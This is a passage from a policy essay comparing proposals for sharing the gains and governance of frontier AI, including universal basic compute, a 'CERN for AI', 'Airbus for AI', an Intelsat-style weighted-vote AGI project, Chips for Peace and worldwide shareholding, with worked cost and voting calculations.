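Shares have the opposite weakness when the winner is a company that nobody expected. If the government had taken 5% of every AI company in 2026 and a start-up founded in 2029 overtook them all, the public would own 5% of the older companies and none of the start-up. A tax would apply to the start-up as soon as it made money. S. 4825 addresses this problem by covering any new company whose AI receipts pass $200 million, but a voluntary gift of shares does not solve it.

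A government that buys shares at the market price pays for the profits already built into that price, so it gains only if AI does better than investors expect. The public can expect a large gain only if the company hands over shares for free or well below the market price, which works like a tax.

Altman proposed a mixture of the two in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain size would pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares, to a fund that made payments to every adult citizen. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years. Investors would have time to adjust, and new companies would start paying once they grew large enough. Companies without profits could also pay, because they can always issue shares. The tax would avoid the shock of S. 4825, but it would still reduce the return on every future investment.

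### Payment in computing power

Altman has also wondered whether people should receive computing power instead of money. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, he called this universal basic compute. Each person would get a portion of a future model's computing power, and could use it, sell it or donate it to something like cancer research.

Each person's share would currently be small. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing. If it divided a tenth of that among 340 million Americans, each would receive computing worth about $12 a year, slightly more than their share of the income from a 5% stake in OpenAI.

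The value of a slice would depend on how it was defined. If the company promised each person a fixed number of answers, falling prices could reduce their value from $12 to less than $1 in a year. If it promised a fixed fraction of its computers, the slice would rise or fall with the company's computing capacity. Altman's idea makes the most sense if everyone needs computing and there is never enough of it. A fixed fraction would then be valuable, while a fixed sum of money might buy less each year.

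A person who has no use for AI would have to sell their slice to benefit from it. If selling were easy, the scheme would be much like paying cash, but more trouble for the recipient. If millions of people sold at once, the price would fall, and large companies could buy most of the slices cheaply. If the rules forbade selling, the slices would be worth most to programmers and almost nothing to someone who needs to pay the rent.

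Paying citizens in computing also suits the company better than paying them in money, much as donating computing credits suits the companies that give them to the Genesis Mission. A citizen can spend $12 in cash on food or with a rival company, whereas the use of $12 of one company's computing depends on that company's terms of service.

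## Jointly funded public laboratories: CERN for AI and Airbus for AI

Governments could jointly fund a laboratory and own its models from the start, whereas shares, taxes and donated computing give the public part of what companies have built. Most such proposals are named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but few would work the way CERN does.

### How CERN works

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954. Many of their best physicists were leaving for the United States, and none of the twelve could match American or Soviet research on its own. The founding treaty makes CERN an international organisation that no single government controls. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income. On a budget of $1.6 billion a year, a country with a fifth of the members' combined income pays about $320 million, and one with half a percent pays about $8 million.

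Those two countries have equal power in CERN's council. Each member sends two delegates, one from its government and one to represent its scientists, but has only one vote. Chatham House, a London think tank, explains that a simple majority decides most matters.

The treaty also requires CERN to publish its results and stay out of military work. Members can use the machines, and their scientists bring home what they learned, but nobody receives royalties. After a CERN employee invented the World Wide Web in 1989, CERN gave the software away. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) cites an estimate that the web accounts for 2.9% of the world's GDP. People in countries that had never paid for CERN could use the web freely, and much of the profit went to American companies.

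### What suits AI and what doesn't

Hoos and Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, attribute CERN's success to its treaty, stable public funding, independence from industry and single site, among other things. AI researchers could benefit from all of these. For example, a team that needs thousands of chips for five years can't plan its work if its budget changes after every election.

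CERN's practice of publishing everything is harder for an AI laboratory to copy. A paper on the Higgs boson doesn't help anyone undercut a rival or attack a power grid, but a published model might help with both. CERN avoided this problem partly by not having test reactors. In a history of its founding that relies partly on inference, Seifert argues that the United States backed CERN because a laboratory without them would advance science while slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. The beneficial and dangerous uses of AI are harder to separate, since a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help to repair or exploit them.

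CERN's equipment also lasts much longer than AI chips. Its main collider took a decade to build and started up in 2008, whereas AI chips last about four years, so an AI laboratory would soon have to raise much of its construction budget again. Equal votes may also be a problem, because a government that pays forty times as much as its neighbour can accept an equal say over physics papers but may want more control over a model worth billions.

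### Four things called "CERN for AI"

A politician's support for a "CERN for AI" reveals little about which plan they favor, because the label covers such different ones. According to an author's reply, written with Claude's help, to a reader of *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. Some are for a publicly funded counterweight to the AI companies, and others are for an international institute that tests models for safety, shared computing to make Europe more competitive, or a joint project to build frontier models.

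These plans would require very different things of AI companies. A safety institute would probably not own the most capable models, as Chatham House points out, so companies would have to let it examine theirs. A shared computing centre needs only chips and users. Some versions of the joint builder would require companies to stop competing altogether. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single facility for all frontier training runs, alongside an agency that would let countries collect large numbers of chips only if they accepted checks. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* proposes a similar body, called MAGIC, and a ban on training models above a set size anywhere else. MAGIC would share the benefits with all signatory countries.

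### The Centre for Future Generations' design

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has published the most detailed plan for the counterweight. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) proposes a European laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would cost €30–35 billion over three years.

The proposed laboratories would do without a treaty like CERN's, which took almost four and a half years from the first public proposal to ratification. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU set up a joint undertaking, a legal body through which the EU, governments and companies can fund research together. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking behind Europe's public supercomputers, was working ten months after it was proposed. But it struggled to hire specialists and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023, five years after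 it started work.

Juijn and colleagues, also at CFG, estimated the cost at €31.5 billion:

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia superchips, each with two AI chips | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
| 3,000 staff at €500,000 a year each | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |

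Most of the money would have to come at the start, from the EU, member governments and some companies. Later the laboratory could license its models, rent out spare computing capacity, and let companies fund particular programmes in return for a share of the intellectual property. The initial money would be hard to raise, because the laboratory would cost roughly four fifths as much each year as Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, which has about €95 billion for seven years. Juijn and colleagues suggest that EU countries could borrow jointly or pool their money with companies.

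Political representatives of the member countries would sit on the board. Their votes would depend partly on how much each country invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the director and approve the release of major models, but stay out of daily work. Companies that provide funding could advise but not vote. Hoos and Irgens would prefer to take only public funds, as CERN does.

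Full members would pay more, vote and have access to sensitive work. EU countries could join at this level, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Partial members would pay less and get only the less sensitive research and products. The board could suspend or expel a country that passed on secret technology, although this wouldn't recover the technology.

The rules for sharing a model would depend on how dangerous it is. The laboratory would publish the weights of models that are safe to release. It would license riskier models to trusted firms, which could build products on them and would pay towards the laboratory's programmes. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and sell only their answers. The maize farmer could therefore benefit from the weaker models for free, but she would probably have to pay for the strongest, as she would with a company.

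Any surplus could go back to the members, although a joint undertaking usually reinvests it unless its board decides otherwise. Juijn and colleagues want a shareholder system that helps small countries while rewarding large investors, but they don't give a formula. Suppose the laboratory had 30 members and divided half of a €1 billion surplus equally and the other half in proportion to contributions. A country that paid 20% of the cost would receive about €117 million, and one that paid 0.5% would receive about €19 million, almost four times what it would get from a purely proportional split.

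### What such a laboratory could build

At $1.17 to the euro, CFG's three-year budget is $35–41 billion, about what Anthropic now spends on computing in one year. The comparison slightly understates what the laboratory would get for its money, because it would own its machines and could keep using them after the three years.

Those machines could still train a very large model. Each of the 400,000 chips can do about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 25% utilisation, a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take:

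9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (400,000 × 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.25) ≈ 3.8 million seconds, or about six weeks

The research around the run would take much longer. If the final run used a tenth of the research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, the whole project would occupy every chip for more than a year and leave none to serve users. Frontier runs would also get larger during construction. If the largest runs grew only as fast as their cost has, 2.4-fold a year, a frontier run two years later would take the same machines about eight months.

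The laboratory could probably produce one model as good as the best of 2026, somewhat late, but it couldn't keep pace with several companies. It would do better at following them, since CFG's plan would spend more than 40 times as much a year on data centres as the Chinese developer Z.ai recently spent on research computing.

### Airbus for AI

Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, worry that a CERN-style consortium would produce good research that hardly anyone uses. Public money has already paid for Sweden's GPT-SW3, Singapore's SEA-LION and Spain's Salamandra, but national laboratories have few people who know how to turn a model into a product. Private firms also struggle to win customers. In mid-2025, the chatbot from the French company Mistral had less than 4% of the French market.

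They would rather copy Airbus, which France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, created to compete with American aircraft makers. Britain made the wings, Germany the fuselage and Spain the tail, and France assembled the aircraft. In the AI version, middle powers such as Canada, Japan, Germany and South Korea would each choose a national body, either a company such as Mistral or a public laboratory. These bodies would together form a Public AI Company to carry out the expensive first stage, training base models, and sell access to them.

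Each national body would then adapt a base model to its own language and customers. It would own and run the result, much as the airline Iberia owns and flies its planes. An essay in the Taipei Times (2025) adds that the base models would be open-source and free to all. The farmer's government could therefore take one without joining, but would have to pay to adapt and run it. Some national bodies might operate as regulated utilities, required to offer everyone an affordable service.

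Tan and colleagues don't give a total budget. They would start with two laboratories, ten people and about $150,000 of computing over three months, using existing models, and leave a $2 billion frontier model for later. More money may be available, since G7 governments committed over $18 billion to public AI infrastructure in 2024–25, though that would cover Anthropic's computing for less than six months.

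The comparison with Airbus is weakest on sales. Airbus could sell to a small number of airlines, many of them state-owned, so governments could help guarantee orders. AI services have hundreds of millions of users who can switch to a rival in minutes. Governments could promise to use the Public AI Company's models in public services, but that would help the company survive with a poor product. Tan and colleagues therefore want clear milestones and a plan for closing the company if it misses them. They also oppose permanent national quotas, because each government will want contracts for its own firms.

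### Brundage's plan to merge frontier projects

Neither of these laboratories would restrict what OpenAI or Google could build. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that companies and countries gradually merge their frontier work into one civilian project. He argues that a project far ahead of all others could slow down for safety without fear of losing its lead.

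The partners would first build chips and data centres secure enough to withstand attacks by the most capable governments, since thieves could otherwise steal everything the project learned. They would then work together on safety research and agree on how much risk to accept. Only after that would they pool their trade secrets and computing power to build AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would distribute the benefits around the world.

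One company might start by committing 1% of its computing, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. At Anthropic's current spending, 1% is worth about $400 million a year. The partners could also make promises that take effect only once enough others have joined, so that nobody takes a large risk alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a similar path for the United States and its allies, which would begin with a pilot project and absorb the remaining projects later.

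Brundage specifies how people would get access to the models but leaves ownership and commercial rights open. People everywhere could use the strongest models remotely, perhaps with usage limits, and weaker versions more freely. Secure data centres around the world could hold copies of some weaker models, and the project might publish the weights of others. The companies would be unlikely to give up their most valuable secrets before knowing who could sell the results.

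A single project would also concentrate power. Brundage would separate control of the AI from its location, for instance by requiring wide approval for the most important decisions and leaving some to randomly chosen citizens. This protects the public only if the data centre operators obey those decisions. The table compares the plan's rules with those of the other laboratories and the two existing efforts described next.

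| Arrangement | Who owns the model | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| CFG's laboratory | The laboratory, sometimes sharing rights with companies that paid | Everyone, licensed firms or paying customers, depending on the danger |
| Airbus for AI | National bodies own their adapted versions | Everyone can use the base model, and each national body serves its own users |
| Brundage's project | Undecided | Everyone, with more limits on stronger models |
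| EU gigafactories | Normally whoever trains it | Whoever the owner allows |
| Apertus | Its Swiss developers, under an open licence | Everyone |

### What already exists

In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced plans for a partnership "akin to" CERN. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) reports that one of the Commission's chief scientific advisers called it a great initiative. The largest part of the Commission's plans is a network of AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres. The Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five of them, each with around 100,000 advanced chips.

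Hoos and Irgens complain that the Commission is playing with words, because nothing in its plans resembles CERN. They have a point, since a gigafactory supplies computing and has no research programme of its own. Five gigafactories would together have about 500,000 chips, more than CFG wanted for its laboratory. But they would be in different places and serve many customers, so Europe could still lack a frontier project after buying enough hardware for one.

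Switzerland has built a model. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, and they published its training data and methods as well as its weights. The larger version has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

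GPT-6 Astra's training run was about 150 times as large as Apertus's. Apertus can't compete with such a model, but its training data covers more than 1,000 languages, including many that companies have little interest in. Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* describes how public and private computing centres in countries including Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia pooled capacity to offer Apertus for free. This didn't require a treaty, but any centre can presumably stop contributing at any time.

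### Too slow, too small or the wrong priority

EuroHPC's quick start fairly answers the worry that a public laboratory would take too long to set up, but agreeing on a site could take longer than the legal work. A Commission source told Science|Business that EU countries would struggle to agree on one site for a CERN-like facility. CFG would spread the less sensitive research across Europe and use up to five computing sites, so more governments would have something to host. That makes agreement easier but also brings the plan closer to the scattered spending that CFG criticises.

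A more serious doubt is whether a second-best model would be worth paying for. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, notes that even xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now rents computing power to Anthropic, and doesn't think firms just behind the frontier see much of a business in staying there. The usual answer is that Europe would be buying insurance against losing access to foreign AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges countries outside the United States and China to act together before they become more dependent on the two. CFG's laboratory would cost about €11 billion a year. If losing foreign AI for a year would cost the EU 1% of its GDP, or about €180 billion, a laboratory that could prevent the whole loss would be worth its price as long as the chance of such a loss was more than about 6% a year.

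But published weights already provide much of this insurance. Nobody can withdraw a model that Europeans have downloaded, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, at least in cyber capabilities. In a crisis, Europe might lack the computers to run them, which is a better argument for gigafactories than for a new frontier laboratory. A laboratory would matter more if developers stopped publishing their weights, or if governments didn't trust foreign models to run a power grid.

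Some critics fear that a public laboratory would join the race to build larger models. Juijn and colleagues reply that it shouldn't try to beat American companies at their own methods. It would instead back between three and ten neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the AI industry spends only about 2% of its research budget on safety, so there is plenty of neglected work. Still, more than three quarters of the laboratory's budget would go on data centres designed to match those of the leading companies, and a government that had paid for them would probably want the laboratory to produce a famous model.

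*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that safety depends less on research than on political will and enforcement. It proposes a treaty banning the most dangerous uses and kinds of AI, followed by an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear sites. The author would support merging the leading companies' projects during a pause in AI development, but doesn't expect their chief executives to agree.

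Supporters of a joint laboratory can reply that governments could do both. The Future of Life Institute's plan needs inspectors to stop secret training runs elsewhere, and Brundage's secure chips could make such inspections easier. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, about 4% of what CFG's laboratory would cost, so money is not the main obstacle. But ministers have limited time to negotiate, and voters are more likely to support a laboratory that promises jobs and contracts than an agency that tells companies to stop.

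## An international project with weighted shares, modelled on Intelsat

A government paying for half of a frontier AI project would be unlikely to accept CERN's rule of one vote per member. Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run the first worldwide network of communications satellites, tied each member's votes to the money it put in. William MacAskill of Forethought wants countries to govern the development of AGI in much the same way.

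### How Intelsat divided costs, votes and returns

A 1962 American law created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in 1964. The members would own the satellites together, COMSAT would manage them, and other companies would build them under contract.

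Each member had a quota, based on forecasts of its international telephone traffic. The quota fixed its share of the construction costs, ownership and votes. The treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), estimated those costs at $200 million. Britain, with a quota of 8.4%, therefore had to contribute $16.8 million and had 8.4 votes out of 100.

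Users paid a charge for each unit of satellite capacity. Part of it covered running costs, and the rest repaid the members' investment with a return, again by quota. A member whose use matched its quota was largely paying itself, while one that invested more than it used earned money from the others. Members' companies could also win building contracts roughly in line with the quotas, but only if their bids were as good as anyone else's.

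Counting telephone traffic favoured the United States, partly because calls to places such as Hawaii counted too. Forethought puts the opening American share at 60.1% and its lowest possible level at 50.5%. The treaty's own list gives 61.0%. New members could take at most 17% between them, and everyone else's quota shrank in proportion, so on the treaty's figures the floor was:

61.0% × 0.83 ≈ 50.6%

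The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. On fourteen important matters, including budgets, prices and the type of satellite, it needed another 12.5 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so at least one European country had to agree. But if the members were still deadlocked after 60 days over an early satellite design, budget, contract or launch, 8.5 extra votes were enough. At their original quotas, Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly that many, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions.

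### Why the United States accepted partners

The United States could have built the system alone. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and had ordered the first satellite before the interim agreements existed. Foreign governments had not pressed for a joint project. But the Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, and American leaders wanted a quick success that developing countries would share in. They also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. Its planned satellites needed expensive ground stations and would mostly have served rich countries.

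There was also a practical reason. A satellite telephone link to Nairobi was useless without a ground station in Kenya. Countries also had to agree on radio frequencies in a body where each had one vote.

The United States can train and run an AI model in its own data centres without a foreign partner, but it relies on its allies for the chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC in Taiwan uses to print most advanced chips. As Forethought points out, this gives the allies more bargaining power than they had over satellites, though that power could fade once the United States owns enough chips to build AGI.

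### How the American share shrank and the members sold up

To get the interim agreements quickly, the United States promised to renegotiate them later, when it expected its technical lead to be smaller. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. From then on, investment shares followed actual use, and no country's representative could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much that country used the system. Under the treaty (United Nations, 1981), an important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their votes. With 40%, the United States could block a decision by the first route, but on a board of about twenty, the other governors could use the second to overrule it and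 two allies. By 1979, COMSAT had also given up its management role.

Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business. Because it had to charge every country the same price, competition on busy routes also reduced its earnings in places without cables. The end of the Cold War gave the United States much less reason to pay for goodwill, and in 2001 the members privatised Intelsat.

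A small treaty organisation, ITSO, survived the sale of the satellites. A quarter of a century later, its members are still working out how to protect the orbital positions and radio frequencies they consider their common heritage. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) deals with carrying out an amendment approved for this purpose in 2007.

### The design of an "Intelsat for AGI"

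In January 2026 Forethought published MacAskill's proposal, with a draft treaty, for a project with nine founding countries. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other governments and very large companies could buy in later.

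| Shareholder | Equity | Pays for it? | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | No | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Yes | Countries only |

Investors would pay the whole cost for 90% of the equity, because countries in good standing would get the other 10% for free. If the project cost $1 trillion, the United States, with 52% of the equity, would pay 52/90 of that, or about $578 billion.

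To be in good standing, a country must not have attacked the members, and must not have trained a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations without the project's permission. That limit is just above the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run. Members would need permission too, which they could get by letting the project check that the new model couldn't do much of the work of AI research.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its models. It would own the results and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Like Brundage, MacAskill wants the project to have a large enough lead that it can slow down for safety.

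OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a great deal under this plan. Investors value them at almost $3 trillion together, largely because they expect the companies to own the best models. The plan would make them contractors, and the draft includes no compensation for their shareholders.

Like the first Intelsat treaty, the draft sets temporary terms. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead to shrink before the second negotiation. But a country that had just built AGI might be further ahead than before and have less reason to give anything up.

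### Counting the votes

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) calls this the core of the plan. Other countries would get real influence over a small number of questions, and members would avoid arguing about the rest.

Those questions need two thirds of the votes. They include which company builds the AI, what limits apply to its behaviour, when to release a model or its weights, which countries are in good standing, and any change to the treaty. If every share carries a vote, the nine founders have 52% + 15% = 67%, just above the 66.7% they need. Any founder with more than a third of a percentage point of the votes could then block a decision, unless a later buyer or a country in good standing voted for it.

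But not every share would carry a vote. Companies can't vote, and the draft lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership, so countries in good standing may have no votes either. If the two-thirds rule counts only the shares that can vote, the American part grows:

| Shares that can vote | United States | Other founders | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
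| All | 52% | 15% | No |
| All except the free 10% | 57.8% | 16.7% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 19.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | 22.4% | Yes |

The United States would hold two thirds of the votes on its own once 22 of every 100 shares had no vote. That would happen if companies bought nearly all the shares on sale, and it could also happen on the first day, before anyone had bought them.

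The main text of the proposal prevents this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision, so the United States always needs five of its allies. The draft treaty leaves out this requirement, so the United States could sometimes change the treaty by itself, including the parts that protect everyone else.

### What $1 trillion of profit would pay

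Paying out profits isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could decide alone to spend them all on the next data centre. Suppose instead that the project pays out $1 trillion in one year. The United States receives $520 billion, or about $1,500 per American. The other founders share $150 billion, the later buyers $230 billion, and the countries in good standing $100 billion.

Half of that $100 billion is divided equally among countries and half by population. If every UN member except the founders qualified, 184 countries with about 7.5 billion people would share the money, and each country would get $272 million plus $6.67 per inhabitant. In the table, the maize farmer's country is assumed to have 20 million people.

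| Country | Population | Equal part | Population part | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | $272 million | $0.07 million | $272 million | $27,000 |
| The farmer's country | 20 million | $272 million | $133 million | $405 million | $20 |
| India | 1.47 billion | $272 million | $9.8 billion | $10.1 billion | $7 |

If the whole pool were divided by population, everyone would get about $13. The equal part therefore helps the farmer, but it cuts the amount for people in India by almost half. Her $20 is 2.5% of what she lives on in a year. Her government would receive the money, and the draft doesn't require it to pass any on.

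### Access in return for restraint

For a large country, $7 a person is little compensation for giving up frontier AI. The plan relies more on access than on payments. Countries in good standing could pay to use the project's models and trade in products made with AI. They would also receive promises that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Members could also buy the most advanced chips. A country that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

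In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to ration chips by country, sorting countries into tiers and capping sales to many of them. *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* (Turkel, 2025) reports that critics found the system unenforceable and thought it should have constrained adversaries rather than allies. The Trump administration abandoned the rule within months.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) still recommended tiers afterwards, with better treatment for partners such as India and Poland. It also recommended using chips to bargain with countries that could side with either the United States or China, and warned that very strict controls would shut American companies out of major markets. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, preferred giving countries access to useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing.

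Some governments clearly want to join the American group. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) notes that Israel and Qatar joined the same US-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. But joining a diplomatic framework is a much smaller commitment than promising not to train large models. A government asked for that promise would want a stronger guarantee than a chip rule that lasted a few months.

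### What would stop the host from breaking the deal

Half of the project's computing would be in the United States, and so, probably, would the companies that built the models. The plan therefore tries to make the project hard to steal. The other half would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless six of the nine agreed.

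Dividing the weights protects a stored model much better than one in use. A data centre needs the unlocked weights to answer questions, so a government that seized the building might be able to copy them. A switch helps only if it works before the host can disable it. It would also let one nervous government cut off hospitals in the other eight countries. MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse the switches and mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

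The other founders could also stop supplying chip-making machines. This would hurt the United States gradually, as its chips aged and nobody delivered new ones. If it had AGI and expected a decisive advantage within months, it could ignore a penalty that took years to work. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member in that position.

Intelsat had much less to enforce. A member that didn't pay lost its rights after three months, and any member could leave on three months' notice. The draft for AGI has no rule on leaving, though a founder that left with a copy of the model would do far more damage than one that left a satellite network.

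People inside the United States may be a better safeguard than switches. Officials, judges and engineers would all have to go along with a takeover, and foreign staff would probably notice one. The draft would also forbid the project from building an AI loyal to one country or person. A model trained to have no such loyalty might refuse to help its host break the treaty, if the training worked.

### An allied partnership without votes

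In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge proposes a US-led partnership that would give allies less formal power. It resembles the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads, allies share the cost, and those that pay more get more of the technology and a better chance at contracts. The US government would probably make the decisions after consulting its partners, who would have no votes.

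An unhappy ally could still withdraw its money, staff or chip supplies. It could also threaten to join a rival project with European energy and Asian chips. Belfield thinks this threat gives the allies some leverage but doubts they would carry it out, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection.

The partnership wouldn't need to ban private training runs. It would get the newest chips first, perhaps eventually all of them, and sell them on when the next generation arrived. Companies could join the partnership or work with smaller models and older chips. People in the participating countries could use the new models remotely, or a licensed organisation in each country could hold a copy and adapt it.

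Belfield expects an allied project to be safer and more legitimate than one run by a company or a single government, but ranks it as the least feasible of the three. All its data centres would be in the United States, which could therefore break this deal more easily than MacAskill's. Belfield doesn't settle what other countries should receive, leaving that to later research.

### Chips for Peace

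*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a plan named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Companies would continue to build frontier AI, and governments would promise to regulate the most dangerous models at home, share the benefits of safe ones, and stop outsiders from acquiring dangerous capabilities.

Each promise makes the others easier to keep. A country that accepts costly safety rules gets benefits in return, and export controls stop a country without such rules from undercutting it. The governments that expect to gain most from AI would pay. Recipients could choose among cheap access to models, reserved computing power, help with adapting models to local needs, and cash. O'Keefe doesn't say how much they should get, but wants them to help write the terms from the start.

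Inspectors and other members would check whether each country kept its promises. A country that broke them could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. The United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so most countries would take the threat seriously. The threat would be much less effective against the United States, which supplies much of what an expelled member would lose.

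A recipient could take donated chips and model weights and then leave, which is another reason to share cash or remote access instead. O'Keefe worries more that governments may go easy on their own leading companies, or start building frontier AI themselves and then have to regulate their own projects.

### Too much power in too few hands

One project with a near-monopoly on AGI would hold more power than any of today's developers. Belfield estimates that an allied project might replace about four frontier projects with one, which would also leave less room for different approaches. MacAskill's plan is meant to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence, yet it gives one country 52% of the equity and most daily decisions. He would answer that the likely alternative is an American project with no partners.

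About 760 million people, or 9% of humanity, live in the nine founding countries, which would hold 67% of the equity. MacAskill accepts that this is unjust to everyone else but suspects it may be the only arrangement the United States would join. Other countries could buy shares, but only those that provided more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. In a $1 trillion project, a seat would cost more than $10 billion.

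Small members of Intelsat could combine their investment quotas to appoint a joint representative to its Board of Governors. From 1973, any five members from the same region could also apply to send one together, even if they had invested almost nothing, and up to five such groups could hold seats at once. Adding the same rule to an AGI treaty would barely reduce American control, and it would give regions with little invested a representative on the board.

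### How China might respond

China could buy some of the 23%, or stay outside in good standing and receive about $10 billion from a $1 trillion payout. Neither offer is generous to a country that might otherwise build frontier AI itself. To make it easier for China to join, the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founders and lets it invest later under the name Chinese Taipei. Taiwan would then have no founder's vote, even though it is home to TSMC.

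O'Keefe warns that export controls would be much less effective if China built its own chip industry. China might also respond to a monopoly with spying, cyberattacks or worse. Belfield argues that an allied project would frighten China less than a purely American one, because a president would struggle to keep plans for a surprise attack secret with half a dozen allies involved. But Chinese leaders may not see much difference between the United States and its closest allies.

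*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the United States and China back the same laboratory. This would remove the main reason to race, but each government would have to trust the other with a technology both consider vital to their security. Belfield thinks such a project is neither feasible nor desirable because the risk of theft is too high.

Sharing only among friendly countries has the same problem on a smaller scale, since each additional member makes a leak more likely. A reply in the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests sharing less than Intelsat did and requiring members to meet strict security standards. It adds that countries in a joint project have less reason to build, and perhaps publish, frontier models of their own.

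### Slow decisions and MacAskill's doubts

Intelsat's members took two years to agree on interim terms and almost four to replace them. The F-35 programme is notorious for delays and rising costs. Slow decisions would matter more in a project that had banned its competitors, because nobody else could offer an alternative if it chose a poor design. But MacAskill wants the project to be able to pause during an intelligence explosion, and requiring six governments to agree before each release would make pausing easier.

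His support for the plan is tentative. In the note published by Forethought, he describes it as unfinished work that he doesn't intend to continue, and expects many of the details to be wrong. He worries about bureaucracy, concentrated power and how unusual such a regime would be. He has become more hesitant since first writing it, because he now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons.

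If he is right about that, there is less reason to take AGI away from private companies, and more reason to consider alternatives such as Bostrom's plan to spread their shares around the world. But in an interview recorded in February 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill still considered a coalition of democracies a safer builder of superintelligence than any single country or company.

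## Worldwide private shareholding in AI companies

Bostrom's 2025 model, Open Global Investment, would leave AGI to companies and encourage people and governments everywhere to buy their shares. Buying a share in a listed company requires no treaty and usually costs a few hundred dollars at most, whereas a country outside MacAskill's founding group would have to invest more than $10 billion to get a seat on the board of a $1 trillion project. Bostrom describes his model as roughly the status quo and offers it for comparison with other plans, without strong conviction that it is the best one.

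### How the model would work

One or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to the public. Individuals, pension funds and state investment funds can buy them, including those from rival countries, perhaps with a limit of 20% per country. Everyone can buy ordinary shares, but a company might sell shares with extra votes only to citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI.

The host government, probably the United States, regulates the companies. It can vet their staff, block an unsafe product or stop development until a company meets its standards. If it wants a single AGI company, it can also let that company buy its rivals. In return, it promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

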